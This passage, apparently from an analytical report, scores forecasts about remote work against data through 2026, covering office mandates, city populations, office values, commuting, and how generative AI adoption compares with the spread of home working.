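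Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, ended its promise in November 2022. Facebook's parent company told office-based staff in 2023 to come in three days a week. Zuckerberg's forecast has until 2030 to come true, but across the economy only 12% of full-time employees were fully remote in the year to August 2026, while 26% were hybrid and 62% were fully on site.

A September 2020 survey of mostly larger firms probably also overestimated remote work. The Conference Board, a business research group, asked employers what share of their staff would mainly work remotely a year after the pandemic subsided. Barrero and colleagues put the average answer at about 24%, up from 6% before the pandemic. The Census Bureau found that about 14% of workers mainly worked at home in 2023. Any overestimate was smaller than this ten-point gap suggests, because large firms have a greater share of office jobs than the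 average employer.

### Chief executives and the full return

Reed Hastings of Netflix took the opposite view, saying in 2020 that he saw no positives in home working. Tim Cook of Apple made what turned out to be the best forecast of the three. He said that being apart was not the same as being together, but that firms would not go back to their old ways because some things worked well virtually.

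The consulting firm KPMG has asked the heads of large companies about this repeatedly. They all run businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table shows the share who expected office staff to be back in the office full time within three years:

| Survey | United States | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 34% | – |
| August–September 2023 | 62% | 64% |
| Early 2024 | 34% | – |
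| July–August 2024 | 79% | 83% |
| 2025 | – | 34% at most |

The American figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Fortune (2023), and those for 2024 from KPMG (2024). The last row is based on Information Age (2025), an Australian technology magazine, which reports that 66% of chief executives worldwide by then expected hybrid work. In Australia, the share expecting a full return to the office fell from more than 80% to just over 20% in a year.

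KPMG (2023) reported that 64% of 1,325 chief executives predicted a full return to the office by 2026. With a few weeks of 2026 left, this has not happened. Fully on-site workers make up 62% of full-time employees, but they include nurses, drivers and shop staff, most of whom never had the choice to work at home. Among full-time employees with a university degree, about half still work at home at least one day a week.

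The swings in these forecasts are harder to explain than their error. The share of American chief executives expecting a full-time return to the office rose from 34% to 79% within a few months of 2024, while their employees' working habits hardly changed. People with master's and doctoral degrees worked 36.0% of their days at home in both 2023 and 2024. The press treated each swing as settling the matter. Fortune (2024) reported in April that "defeated" chief executives had accepted hybrid work, four months before the share peaked, and Information Age used similar words a year later.

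KPMG may have surveyed different people each time or worded the question slightly differently, but that can't fully explain a jump of 45 points. The answers probably reflect what chief executives wanted, or what they thought other leaders were about to do, at least as much as what they planned. Paul Knopp, who chairs KPMG in the United States, attributed the 2023 rise to a growing belief that people were more productive when they worked together in the office. When the same results came out, Jon Holt, the head of KPMG's British firm, said some hybrid working was likely to remain useful for recruiting and keeping good people.

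These chief executives had more control over the outcome than almost any other forecaster in the history of the subject. Alexander Graham Bell's forecast of the telephone system was better because he controlled his network. But a chief executive who orders staff into the office can't stop them leaving for a competitor that lets them work at home two days a week. To get people back, 87% of the chief executives said in 2023 that they were likely to link pay or promotion to attendance, and 86% of those in the United States said in 2024 that they would reward people who made the effort to come in.

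### What the mandates changed

Some companies did carry out the threat. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced on 16 September 2024 that office staff would have to come in five days a week from January 2025, according to SHRM, an American association for human resources managers. They had been coming in three days a week. JPMorgan Chase ordered its remaining hybrid staff back full time from March 2025, and Microsoft began requiring three days a week near its headquarters in early 2026.

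The largest single return-to-office order came from the US government. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to the presidency, Donald Trump told the heads of federal agencies to end remote work arrangements and bring employees back full time, with room for exemptions. In Australia, Peter Dutton, then leader of the opposition, promised to force public servants back into the office but dropped the promise during the 2025 election campaign.

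These orders affected many people, but only a small part of the national workforce. The United States has roughly 160 million workers, so about 4 million people would each have to give up two home days a week to lower the national share of home days by one percentage point. Amazon has about 350,000 corporate employees worldwide. Even if all of them were in the United States and gave up two days each, the share would fall by less than a tenth of a point. The federal government has about 2.3 million civilian employees outside the postal service. If all of them had worked half the week at home and then stopped, the share would have fallen by about 0.7 points, but many of them had never worked at home.

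The measured share of days worked at home has fallen slowly. Among people whose highest qualification is a four-year degree, it was 37.2% in 2022, 33.8% in 2024 and 30.8% so far in 2026, according to the SWAA. The share fell 3.4 points in the two years before the best-known five-day orders took effect and 3.0 points in the two years after, so the orders did not obviously speed up the decline. However, most of the later fall came between 2025 and 2026, as you would expect if employers took time to enforce their rules. The 2026 figure also leaves out the end of the year, and December was the highest of the five winter months in the monthly series. Among people with no education beyond high school, the share has barely moved, from 20.3% in 2022 to 19.1%.

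Employers enforce attendance rules loosely. Emanuel and Harrington find that people come in about one day a week less than their employer asks. At that rate, a firm that requires five days in the office gets about four, which is in practice a hybrid arrangement.

### Remote work from the office

Office attendance is also a poor measure of whether people work together. In September 2026 Emanuel and Harrington surveyed full-time American employees with university degrees, 1,835 of whom passed their quality checks. They asked each person about their last day in the office. Roughly half of those days consisted entirely of video calls or solo work.

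On their last office day, 70.6% of respondents had at least one teammate who was not there. Half had no fully in-person meeting, and more than a third had no meeting with anyone else in the room. Oddly, 37% had at least one video meeting even though every participant was in the same office that day, apparently because joining from a desk was easier than booking a room.

Teams are incomplete in the office mainly because their members are spread out. Some 37% of respondents had a teammate who was fully remote or based at another of the company's offices, and they made up just over half of the people whose team was incomplete. At one Fortune 500 company, for which Emanuel and Harrington had personnel records, eight employees in ten had a team based entirely in one office before the pandemic, and four in ten do now. Companies also advertise the same job in more places than they used to. Ordering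 employees in five days a week can't fix this, because each person goes to their own nearest office.

The finding increases the apparent amount of remote work. Among full-time employees with degrees, the SWAA puts about 31% of working days at home. If half of the remaining 69% include no in-person meeting with a colleague, only about a third of graduates' working days include one. If office days without such a meeting count as remote work, a measure that counts only days at home would miss about half of the total. Emanuel and Harrington say that such measures miss up to three-quarters. If half of office days are remote, missing three-quarters would require people to spend only about a seventh of their days at home, far below the SWAA's figure for graduates.

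Some of these days are only loosely "remote", though. An accountant who spent a day in 2015 alone at a desk with a spreadsheet would have counted too, and the survey has no earlier round to show whether such days have become more common. Time diaries do show that Americans now spend more time physically alone on office days than before the pandemic. Sitting near colleagues can also be useful without any meetings. At the American retailer that Emanuel and Harrington studied earlier, new call-centre staff seem to have relied on asking the person beside them. The survey's respondents came from Prolific, an online panel, so they may do more screen work than other graduates.

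Even with those reservations, office attendance has only partly recovered, and the collaboration that chief executives gave as their reason for wanting it has recovered much less. It is therefore misleading to say that the office has returned. People who expected most office work to stay remote were wrong about where graduates would work, but they predicted fairly well how graduates would interact.

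### Why forecasts improved after the jump

Forecasters before 2020 had to predict when employers would allow home working, and nobody had a good way to do that. By 2021 employers had been forced to allow it, so forecasters only had to predict how much of the change employers would reverse. The answer had to lie between 5% and 45% and would be known within about two years, whereas Jack Nilles had drawn his curve 40 years ahead.

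Another strength of the SWAA was that it measured employers' plans, whereas most early forecasts counted the people who could work at home and polls counted those who wanted to. Employers' plans reflect both what is possible and what the employer will accept, and the workers who reported them had already seen remote work in practice. Their answers also assumed that colleagues, clients and suppliers would be partly remote, which no survey or pilot before 2020 could have done.

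The KPMG surveys show that better information was not enough on its own. The chief executives had lived through the same experiment as their employees, but their forecasts were much further out. One difference is that workers in the SWAA answered about their own week, while the chief executives predicted where office staff in general would work in three years' time. The question about a worker's own week has a fairly definite answer, and errors in thousands of such answers partly cancel out. The question about office staff in general invites people to say what they hope will happen.

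The forecasts made after the jump have also had an easy test so far. Since mid-2022, employers' plans for the coming year have stayed close to the amount people actually work from home, but that amount has changed so little that a forecast of no change would have been about as accurate. The Telework Research Network's forecast for 2016 was accurate in the same way. It extended the existing trend, an approach that would have seemed sensible until March 2020.

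## City centres, offices and travel since 2020

Forecasts made in 2021 of how much people would work at home were off by a few percentage points. Forecasts of the effect on cities varied far more. In August 2020 the writer James Altucher, who part-owned a comedy club in Manhattan, declared New York "dead forever", partly because fast home internet could now replace the office. *The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on US (Global) Cities* (Ramani, Bloom and Alcedo, 2023) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* on the possibility that "the remote-work revolution will eliminate the concept of a metro hub entirely".

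Economists made more cautious, numerical forecasts. Barrero and colleagues forecast in 2021 that spending in major city centres would fall by at least 5–10%. In the World Economic Forum's *Work from home*, Morris Davis, Andra Ghent and Jesse Gregory expected central office rents to fall by about 20% if the supply of offices could not shrink. Gupta, Mittal and Van Nieuwerburgh (2022), in *Work From Home and the Office Real Estate Apocalypse*, estimated that New York's offices would lose 28% of their value in the long run. Salon, Conway and colleagues (2021), in *The potential stickiness of pandemic-induced behavior changes in the United States*, expected people to drive 15% fewer miles to work and make nearly 40% fewer commuting trips by public transport.

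Others feared an "urban doom loop", in which emptier offices bring in less property tax, the city cuts services, more people leave and property loses still more value. *Critical Commentary*, an essay on cities after COVID, made the least dramatic forecast. It predicted that demand for expensive downtown offices would weaken and that well-paid professionals would move to suburbs and small towns near big cities.

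### Population and rents

New York did shrink, quickly. These are the Census Bureau's estimates, in millions, as given in NYC Department of City Planning's *New York City’s Population Estimates and Trends* (2026):

| | April 2020 | July 2021 | July 2022 | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 8.80 | 8.45 | 8.36 | 8.60 | 8.58 |
| Manhattan | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.66 |

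New York City lost about 440,000 people, or 5% of its population, in a little over two years, and has since regained half of them. Manhattan lost more than 7% in 15 months but is now within 2% of its 2020 population, closer than Brooklyn, Queens or the Bronx. If remote work were emptying the city, one would expect Manhattan, which has most of the offices, to be furthest below its 2020 population.

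The recovery, though, is weak evidence that offices are attracting people again. New York still loses more residents to the rest of the United States than it gains from there, at about the pre-pandemic rate. People arriving from abroad accounted for much of the population growth between 2022 and 2024, which stopped when immigration fell.

How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is checked, because population estimates are revised. The Bureau first estimated that New York's population kept falling between 2022 and 2023, then a year later changed this to growth. Its latest revision added 119,000 people to the 2024 figure. The "dead forever" forecast would therefore have looked more accurate in early 2024 than it was.

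*New York rents hit record high despite Mamdani's pledge to lower costs* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports a record median asking rent of $3,785 a month across the city in the third quarter of 2026, and a median of $5,375 in Manhattan. The citywide figure is 27.5% above its pre-pandemic level, but consumer prices have risen by roughly as much, so real rents are about the same as before the pandemic. Rents have held up even though the city has 220,000 fewer residents than in 2020, probably in part because households are smaller and people who work at home want more room. Morris Davis and colleagues predicted this extra demand for space, though they expected it mostly in the outer suburbs.

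Other large cities followed a similar path. According to Brookings' *Big city growth is slowing, reversing a post-pandemic resurgence* (2026), 57 of the 92 cities with more than 250,000 people shrank in 2020–21, but only eight did in 2023–24. The number rose to 32 in 2024–25, mainly because immigration fell. San Francisco lost 6.8% of its population in one year, the steepest loss of any big city, but was one of the few to grow slightly faster in 2024–25 than the year before. Brookings attributes this partly to the AI boom. The *Atlantic* article had suggested that the next Silicon Valley might be nowhere, or everywhere, but so far it remains in much the same place.

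### The donut effect

Most people who left city centres did not go far. In *The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on Cities*, Ramani and Bloom (2021) compared this movement from the centre to the surrounding ring to a donut. They found a large effect in the biggest cities, a smaller one in mid-sized cities and essentially none in small ones.

In *How working from home reshapes cities* (2024), Ramani, Alcedo and Bloom returned to the question with more data, including postal change-of-address records, house prices, car movements and card spending. The 12 largest US cities had lost 8% of their downtown residents (those within two miles of the centre), according to *For major US cities, the ‘donut effect’ persists*, a summary from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Bloom works. Of the households that left, 58% moved to the suburbs of the same city, 29% to smaller cities and 9% to another of the 12.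 Only 4% moved to rural areas, where George Gilder had expected the most talented people to go.

Hybrid work explains how far out people moved. H. G. Wells calculated the width of a city from the length of a daily journey. If people limit their weekly travel instead, someone who used to commute five days a week and now commutes three can live two-thirds further out for the same total. Most of the country is still too far away to commute from. Ramani and colleagues find that the gains fade beyond 15 miles from the centre.

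House prices show the same shift. SIEPR reports that home values had grown 40 percentage points more in the suburbs than in the centres. The movement to the suburbs seems to have stopped. In 2023–24 the main cities of the 56 largest metropolitan areas grew faster than their suburbs, which is unusual, although the suburbs grew faster again a year later. Bloom thinks the donut is no longer growing but will last.

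The spending forecast is harder to score. Barrero and colleagues based it on how much workers said they spent near the office, how many people commuted into each city and how many of those trips would disappear. For example, if commuters provide a third of a centre's spending and come in 20% less often, spending there falls by nearly 7%. City Journal's *Taking Stock of the Work from Home Revolution* reports card data from 118 cities around the world, in which suburban spending rose by 10 to 15 points relative to the centres. If the centres lost about as much as the suburbs gained, their spending fell by between 5% and 8%.

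This would put the forecast in the right range, but partly by luck. The researchers assumed that people would work from home on 20% of workdays, but the share was nearer 26%. By their own method, the fall in spending should then have been about a third larger than forecast, roughly 7–13%. Perhaps people who come in less often spend more on the days they do, or visitors and residents made up some of the difference.

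### What remote work does to the value of an office

Few owners sold office buildings in 2020 and 2021, so there were hardly any prices to show what offices were worth. Gupta and colleagues therefore built a model that treats a building as a bundle of long leases, each with its own rent and expiry date. The model adds up the expected rent, subtracts the running costs and discounts what remains, because future income is worth less than present income, especially if it is risky.

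A modest fall in rent can cause a much larger fall in a building's value. Suppose a building collects $100 in rent a year and costs $50 to run, and buyers want a yearly return of 6% of the price. It is worth $50 divided by 0.06, or $833. If rent falls by 15% and costs stay the same, income after costs falls by 30%, to $35. If buyers also become nervous and want 7%, the building is worth $500, which is 40% less than before.

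The rent part of the estimate comes from records of individual leases in 105 US markets. In the 2024 version of the paper, Gupta and colleagues report that annual lease income fell 15% in real terms between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, from $91 billion to $77 billion. About two-thirds of the fall came from tenants renting less space and the rest from lower rents. Firms that allowed more days of working from home had cut their space more, which is evidence that remote work caused the fall.

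They could not observe how long remote work would keep depressing demand for offices, so they inferred it from share prices. The value that listed owners of New York offices lost in 2020 implied that investors expected the disruption to last until about 2027, which in the model means a 12% chance each year that it ends. On the average path, New York's offices are worth 46.5% less in 2030 than in 2019. If the disruption lasts the whole decade, they are worth 66.6% less. The chance of that is a little over a quarter at 12% a year.

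The estimate has grown with each revision:

| Version | Fall in value in 2020 | Long-run fall |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 32% | 28% |
| Later in 2022 | 45% | 39% |
| October 2024 | 46.7% | 46.5% |

All of these versions appeared after 2020 had ended, so the change from 32% to 47% reflects better data and changes to the model. It is also a fair guide to the method's uncertainty. The published version, Gupta and colleagues (2026), keeps the 46% and estimates the national loss at $556.8 billion. For most markets outside New York, it combines local rent data with the change in New York's ratio of value to rent, which may be too pessimistic for places like Charlotte, where the estimated loss is small.

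### The office market in 2026

Office vacancy has started to fall. It was 18.3% in the second quarter of 2026, down 0.3 points in three months, the biggest quarterly drop since 2015, according to figures from the property firm CBRE cited by Nordqvist (2026) in *Why empty offices affect more than landlords*. Occupancy stabilises in 2026 on the 2024 model's average path, so the model's timing looks very good. Signed leases are still about 9% below the 2015–19 average, and the average rent is up 2.3% on the year at about $38 a square foot, according to Auchincloss (2026) in *What's Next for the U.S. Office Market?*

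Gupta and colleagues also found that tenants were moving to better buildings, and this has continued. Only 12.3% of space in CBRE's top category is vacant, and Cornfield (2026) reports in *Flight to Quality Deepens Divide Among Major U.S. Office Markets* that demand for premium space still outpaces demand for older buildings. Firms need less space per employee, but want it to be good enough that people will come in.

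Manhattan's office market has recovered more than forecasts of an office collapse allowed for. Tenants leased just over 10 million square feet there in the third quarter of 2026, 19.2% above the ten-year average, according to Commercial Observer's *Sunday Summary* (2026). That average includes the worst years of the pandemic, which makes the market look stronger by comparison. But Schiavo (2026), in *Manhattan’s Available Office Supply Falls to Lowest Level Since 2020*, reports that the amount of available space has also shrunk.

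Hybrid work may have reduced the need for desks less than forecasters feared. If everyone in a firm comes in on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, the office is empty for two days a week but the firm still needs a desk for each person. The firm can save space only by spreading people across the week, which means they miss colleagues they came in to see.

The forecast was right that offices would lose a great deal of value and that old buildings would lose the most, but it will take several years to learn whether New York's long-run loss is closer to 28% or 46%. Cornfield puts national office sales at nearly $57 billion for the first ten months of 2026. This shows that buyers have returned, but not how the prices they paid compare with those of 2019. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which lowered the value of nearly all commercial property, including buildings that remote work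 hardly affected.

### Why the doom loop did not spiral

In a doom loop, a city's losses grow without limit because each round causes another at least as large. Suppose offices provide a tenth of a city's revenue and lose 46% of their value, so that revenue falls by 4.6%. If every 1% lost drives away enough people and firms to cost the city another 0.3%, the total loss is painful but settles at about 6.6%.

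Nobody had measured that figure in 2020, and events suggest that it is well below 1%. When services got worse and offices emptied, New York and San Francisco lost residents for a year or two and then began to regain them. Lower property values also take years to show up in tax bills, which gives a city time to adjust. Still, Bloom told SIEPR that the donut effect had put major cities under a lot of fiscal stress, and Voith, Wachter and colleagues (2024) treated the outcome as open in the title of their May paper on city budgets, *Doom Loop or Boom Loop*.

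### Cities with two resting points

*Remote Work and City Structure* (Monte, Porcher and Rossi-Hansberg, 2025) offers an explanation for why some downtowns filled up again while others stayed quiet. It applies to whole cities the kind of tipping logic that can keep one office full or empty.

In their model, each worker chooses between commuting downtown and working at home three days a week. The output of each person downtown is proportional to L^δ, where L is the number of people there and δ measures how much they benefit from being near each other. The average δ, estimated from wages, is 0.067, so if the number of people downtown halves, each remaining person produces about 4.5% less. In the largest cities δ is nearer 0.078 and the loss is a little over 5%. Workers also differ in how much they like being at home, and switching has a cost, such as setting up a home office or buying a car.

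Some cities have only one stable level of commuting, and they drift back to it after an emergency, however many people stayed home. A city can have two stable levels, one high and one low, if having other people downtown is valuable enough compared with the cost of commuting and people are productive enough at home. In normal times such a city stays at one level, but a pandemic can move it to the other. Big, successful cities are the most exposed to this shift because so much of what they offer depends on other people being there.

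Monte and colleagues estimated the model for 278 metropolitan areas using pre-pandemic data and found that 208 had two stable states, including New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles, San Jose and Phoenix. Under the model, the other 70 should have gone back to normal.

They checked this with location data from about 30 million mobile phones. In April 2020, trips to the centre had fallen by about three-quarters in almost all cities, large and small. By the middle of 2022, trips in the 25 largest areas had settled at around 60% of their January 2020 level, and New York and San Francisco were at about 40%. Trips were back to normal on average in the smallest areas, and also in Madison, Wisconsin, and Durham, North Carolina. Differences in the jobs people do seem too small to explain the uneven recovery. In cities that recovered fully, 34% of workers had jobs that could be done from home, compared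 with 43% in cities where trips stayed at least 40% down.

The predictions are much less accurate for individual cities. In July 2022, trips were on average 8% below normal in the cities predicted to recover and 23% below in those that might not. A city's group accounts for only about a seventh of the variation between cities, and adjusting for city size, jobs and industries shrinks the gap between the groups from 14 points to 8. Three-quarters of the cities are in the group that could tip, and the model is also little help in predicting which of them would. *Covid and Cities, Thus Far* (Duranton and Handbury, 2023) reproduces much of what happened using a textbook model of a city in which some workers can work remotely, without any tipping.

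The test also covered something that had already happened, since Monte and colleagues released their first version in July 2023, a year after the phone data end. Their forecast for the future is that the big cities will stay as they are, and house prices support it so far. By November 2024, homes in the largest areas had gained about 7% in value relative to homes half as far from the centre, and the change had not faded, whereas in the smallest areas it had disappeared.

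However, the 40% figure for New York looks too low to be permanent. The subway carried about 70% as many riders in 2024 as in 2019, and firms would be unlikely to lease so much of Manhattan if most of their staff had gone for good. New York may have settled at fewer commuters than before while being much less empty than it was in 2022.

If the model is right, a single firm cannot restore the old downtown by ordering its staff back, because much of the benefit of working there came from being near people who worked for other firms. Monte and colleagues estimate that settling at the lower level reduces people's welfare by 2.3% on average and by 3.2% in New York. The time people save by not commuting makes up for most of what they lose by having fewer others around.

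### Did people travel less?

In 1993 the US Department of Transportation expected 15 million telecommuters to reduce car travel by up to 1.5%. Since 2020 the United States has had several times that many telecommuters, so the forecast has had its first proper test.

Americans drove about 3.26 trillion miles in 2019, 2.9 trillion in 2020 and 3.28 trillion in 2024, according to federal highway statistics. Because the population grew, driving per person was about 3% lower in 2024 than in 2019.

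That is close to what the 2021 forecast of car commuting implied. Salon and colleagues surveyed 7,613 people between July and October 2020 about how they expected to live after the pandemic, and estimated that the distance people drove to work would fall by 15%. Commuting makes up between a quarter and a third of household driving, and households do about three-quarters of all driving, so a 15% cut in commuting would lower total driving by 3% or 4% if nothing else changed.

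But other things did change, and some of them should have cancelled part of the saving. Someone who lived 10 miles from the office and drove there five days a week covered 100 miles. If they now drive in three days a week from a house 17 miles away, they cover 102. People who gave up the train for the car added miles too. Salon and colleagues expected this switch to account for 40% of the lost public transport commutes, nearly as much as people going in less often. Petrol prices, an ageing population and recent immigrants, who tend to drive less, also affect the average, so the 3% cannot all be attributed to remote work.

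Public transport lost far more. Salon and colleagues forecast nearly 40% fewer commuting trips, which implied a fall of about 20% in all trips, since commuting made up half of them. Trips actually fell by a little over 20% between 2019 and 2024. The forecast was very accurate for one based on a survey from the first summer of the pandemic. However, the survey only asked people about their own plans, and the researchers did not forecast the knock-on effects on the wider economy.

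Remote work therefore reduced the number of train and bus passengers by more than the number of cars on the road. It was most common in the big cities with the most public transport, and people who stopped commuting by train had not been driving. Planners in the 1990s had mostly assumed that telecommuters would otherwise drive to work.

### Why the effects on cities were harder to forecast

Forecasters could predict home working by asking workers about their own week, but its effect on offices was harder to predict because a building loses a tenant only when a lease ends. More than half of the leases in force at the end of 2019 had not come up for renewal four years later, so the 15% fall in lease income came mostly from the minority of tenants who had been free to leave. If those tenants account for the whole fall, their spending on offices dropped by about a third. In 2023 a forecaster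 had to guess whether the remaining tenants would cut as deeply when their leases ended. The fall in vacancy in 2026 suggests that they have not, but the last ten-year leases signed before the pandemic run until early 2030.

The future of an empty office building depends on zoning law as well as the market. Most cities limit how owners can turn offices into flats. At the end of 2024 New York extended the right to convert, which had covered buildings put up before 1961, or 1977 in some districts, to those put up before 1991. Conversions bring residents downtown and reduce the supply of offices, which raises the value of those that remain. In 2020 nobody could know whether or when a city council would vote to allow more conversions.

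Moving house is slow and hard to undo. Many people who bought in the suburbs in 2021 borrowed at about 3% for 30 years. Carbonaro gives the average rate on a new mortgage as 6.68% in the third quarter of 2026, so even buyers whose employers have called them back to the office have a strong reason to stay. The donut may have lasted partly because interest rates rose, for reasons unrelated to remote work.

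Other events changed cities at least as much as home working did. A forecaster who knew in 2020 exactly what share of workdays would be spent at home in 2026 would still have needed to predict US immigration policy to forecast New York's population correctly, and the AI boom to forecast San Francisco's.

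## AI adoption compared with the spread of remote work

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* found that 40.5% of American workers were using generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code and images on request) for their jobs in August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. Working from home did not reach that share of workers until employers shut their offices in 2020, so on this count AI has spread much faster. But AI looks a lot like remote work in 2019 in that most of these workers use it for a small part of the week and few firms have changed their staffing because of it.

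### Any use and deep use

The tracker draws on an online survey of about 5,000 adults each quarter. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that 33% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2024. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives a share of 45.2% for May 2026. The August 2026 figure is almost five points lower than May's. With roughly 3,500 workers in each round, chance alone would rarely produce a drop that big, so the mix of people on the panel may have changed, or some people may have stopped using AI for work. From August 2024 to August 2026, the share rose by seven or eight points.

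Surveys of AI use disagree for the same reasons as surveys of home working. Gallup found in February 2026 that half of employees used AI at work at some point in the year and 28% used it daily or weekly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. But SurveyMonkey (2026) reports that three in ten workers use it every day, which is more than Gallup's figure for daily and weekly use combined, so the two can't both be right about the same population.

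The main source on AI use by firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. The Bureau then broadened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, which raised the share to about 18%. By early October 2026 it was 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates a recent average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees. The next figures may not be comparable, because an executive order has since required the Bureau to ask about "Super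 Intelligence" instead.

Executives report much higher adoption. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% said their firm used AI. In the Census figure, a two-person plumbing business counts the same as a bank. Weighting firms by their number of employees raised that figure from 18% to 32% last winter, which closes about a quarter of the gap.

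The table puts the broad measures next to the narrow ones:

| What the figure counts (United States) | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job at all | August 2026 | 40.5% |
| Employees who use AI daily or weekly | February 2026 | 28% |
| Working hours spent using generative AI | August 2026 | 5.3% |
| Working hours that generative AI saves | August 2026 | 2.1% |
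| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| AI-using firms where it did a task an employee used to do | Winter 2025–26 | 10% |
| Firms saying AI cut their total employment in six months | Winter 2025–26 | 2.0% |

If AI users work about as many hours as other people, they spend 13% of their working time using it, or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week, and save about two hours. Remote work followed a similar pattern before the pandemic. A quarter of employees worked at home at least occasionally in 2017–18, but Americans did only about 7% of their full workdays at home in 2019.

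AI had taken over a large number of tasks at roughly one American firm in 800. Among the tenth of AI-using firms where AI took over any task, 71% said it had done so for a small number of tasks and 7% for a large number, up from 2.4% two years earlier.

Firms have forecast their own adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, which was in line with the rate at the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) reported that firms expected use to reach about 22% by autumn 2026, slightly below the actual rate. Employers' plans were also the best predictor of remote work after 2020, and were again slightly low.

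### Exposure and the old counts of information workers

The best-known estimate of exposure is from 2023. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, used a government list of the tasks in each occupation and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes at the same quality. About 15% of tasks met this standard with the model alone, and between 47% and 56% did when they included software that others might build around it. They also estimated that around 80% of workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected.

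Eloundou and colleagues estimated how many workers large language models could affect, just as the count of information workers was an estimate of how many people could work remotely. They said they were not predicting when anyone would adopt the technology.

Exposure is a better measure than the old one because it looks at tasks instead of whole occupations, and because researchers can now check it against use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) made this check in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, the Washington Center working paper, using the survey behind the Harvard tracker. They asked people their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks, and asked which they did and which they used AI for. Depending on the score used, exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations.

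Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their exposure scores would suggest, while managers and professionals have some of the highest rates of use. The National Academy of Engineering also overestimated the change for clerical workers in 1969, when it rated their trips the most replaceable. Both forecasts were based on how routine the work was and left out how much freedom workers had to change how they did it. Bick and colleagues suggest that compliance rules, data privacy and modest technical skills limit clerical workers' use of AI, and they find that occupations with unexpectedly high use tend to offer a lot of autonomy.

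Exposure scores also can't explain why people in the same job differ in whether they use AI. Bick and colleagues found no task for which more than 70% of the people who do it use AI, and in most occupations fewer than half of workers use it. The scores do predict the broad pattern across occupations in Korea, where *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that 51.8% of workers use generative AI for work and that use is higher in more exposed occupations.

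AI companies' chat logs offer another measure, because they show what people ask for. But whoever classifies a chat usually can't see the user's occupation. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats are classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that lists it as a task. That category includes both a lawyer who asks for help with a contract and a scientist who asks for help with a paper. Studies that use these logs to decide which occupations AI affects probably attribute much of its effect to the wrong ones.

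### What slows both technologies

Managers who doubted home workers couldn't see whether those employees were working. When employees use AI, managers can see the output but may not know whether anyone checked it or how long it took. Most companies still have no official AI policy, according to SurveyMonkey, and 35% of workers think junior staff should not be allowed to use AI.

Liability is probably a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for telecommuting. A clerk who processed an insurance claim at home was as responsible for it as one who did so in the office. If an AI system gets the claim wrong, somebody at the firm has to answer for work that no employee did. Bick and colleagues find low adoption in some work involving care or safety, and suggest responsibility as a reason.

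AI adoption most closely resembles the spread of remote work in that firms have to reorganize to gain anything from it. If ten people in a department each save two hours a week by using AI, they free 20 hours, or half a job, but the manager can't remove that half job without rearranging what all ten do. Similarly, hybrid work left desks empty for part of the week, but a firm couldn't give up any of them unless employees shared the rest.

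Few firms have reorganized their work around AI. Among those using it, 64% told the Census Bureau that they had changed nothing about the business to do so. About 15% had trained existing staff, about 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how much they collaborate.

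*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that job cuts are more common in firms that use AI across more business functions and invest more in changing their operations. After accounting for both factors, it finds no significant link between cuts and workers' own use of AI for their tasks. These are correlations, and firms that already planned to cut staff may have invested in AI to do it. Still, the findings suggest that counting AI users is a poor way to forecast job losses.

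### What one worker can do alone

The San Diego employees who wanted to telecommute in 1992 needed a manager's permission, whereas a worker today can open a chatbot without asking. Workers use AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms say the business itself uses it. The gap is larger when firms are weighted by size, at 41% compared with 32%. Some of this use is happening without any decision by the employer.

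AI adoption faces much less of the coordination barrier that kept people in the office, because someone who drafts a report with AI benefits even if nobody else uses it. People also learn by trying AI, as they did with remote work in 2020, but they don't need a pandemic to start. Bick and colleagues find that experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks, and expect use to deepen as people gain experience.

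AI also keeps changing after people have formed a view of it. Broadband and video calls were good enough for most office work well before 2020, and a manager's judgement of remote work would not have become obsolete within a year. The best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Somebody who tried AI in 2024 and gave up has good reason to try again. A 2023 estimate of how exposed jobs are to AI is now out of date, whereas a 1990 count of information workers had not dated in the same way by 1993.

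AI agents can carry out a whole piece of work with little supervision, while a chatbot answers one request at a time. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* takes its title from the result of a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans. Firms could save more by delegating work to AI than they did through remote work. A firm that let a claims clerk work from home still paid the clerk. Ctrip gained about $1,900 a year from each employee at home, mostly by saving on rent. A system that handled claims from start to finish could save most of a salary, which is a much stronger reason to accept the cost of reorganising.

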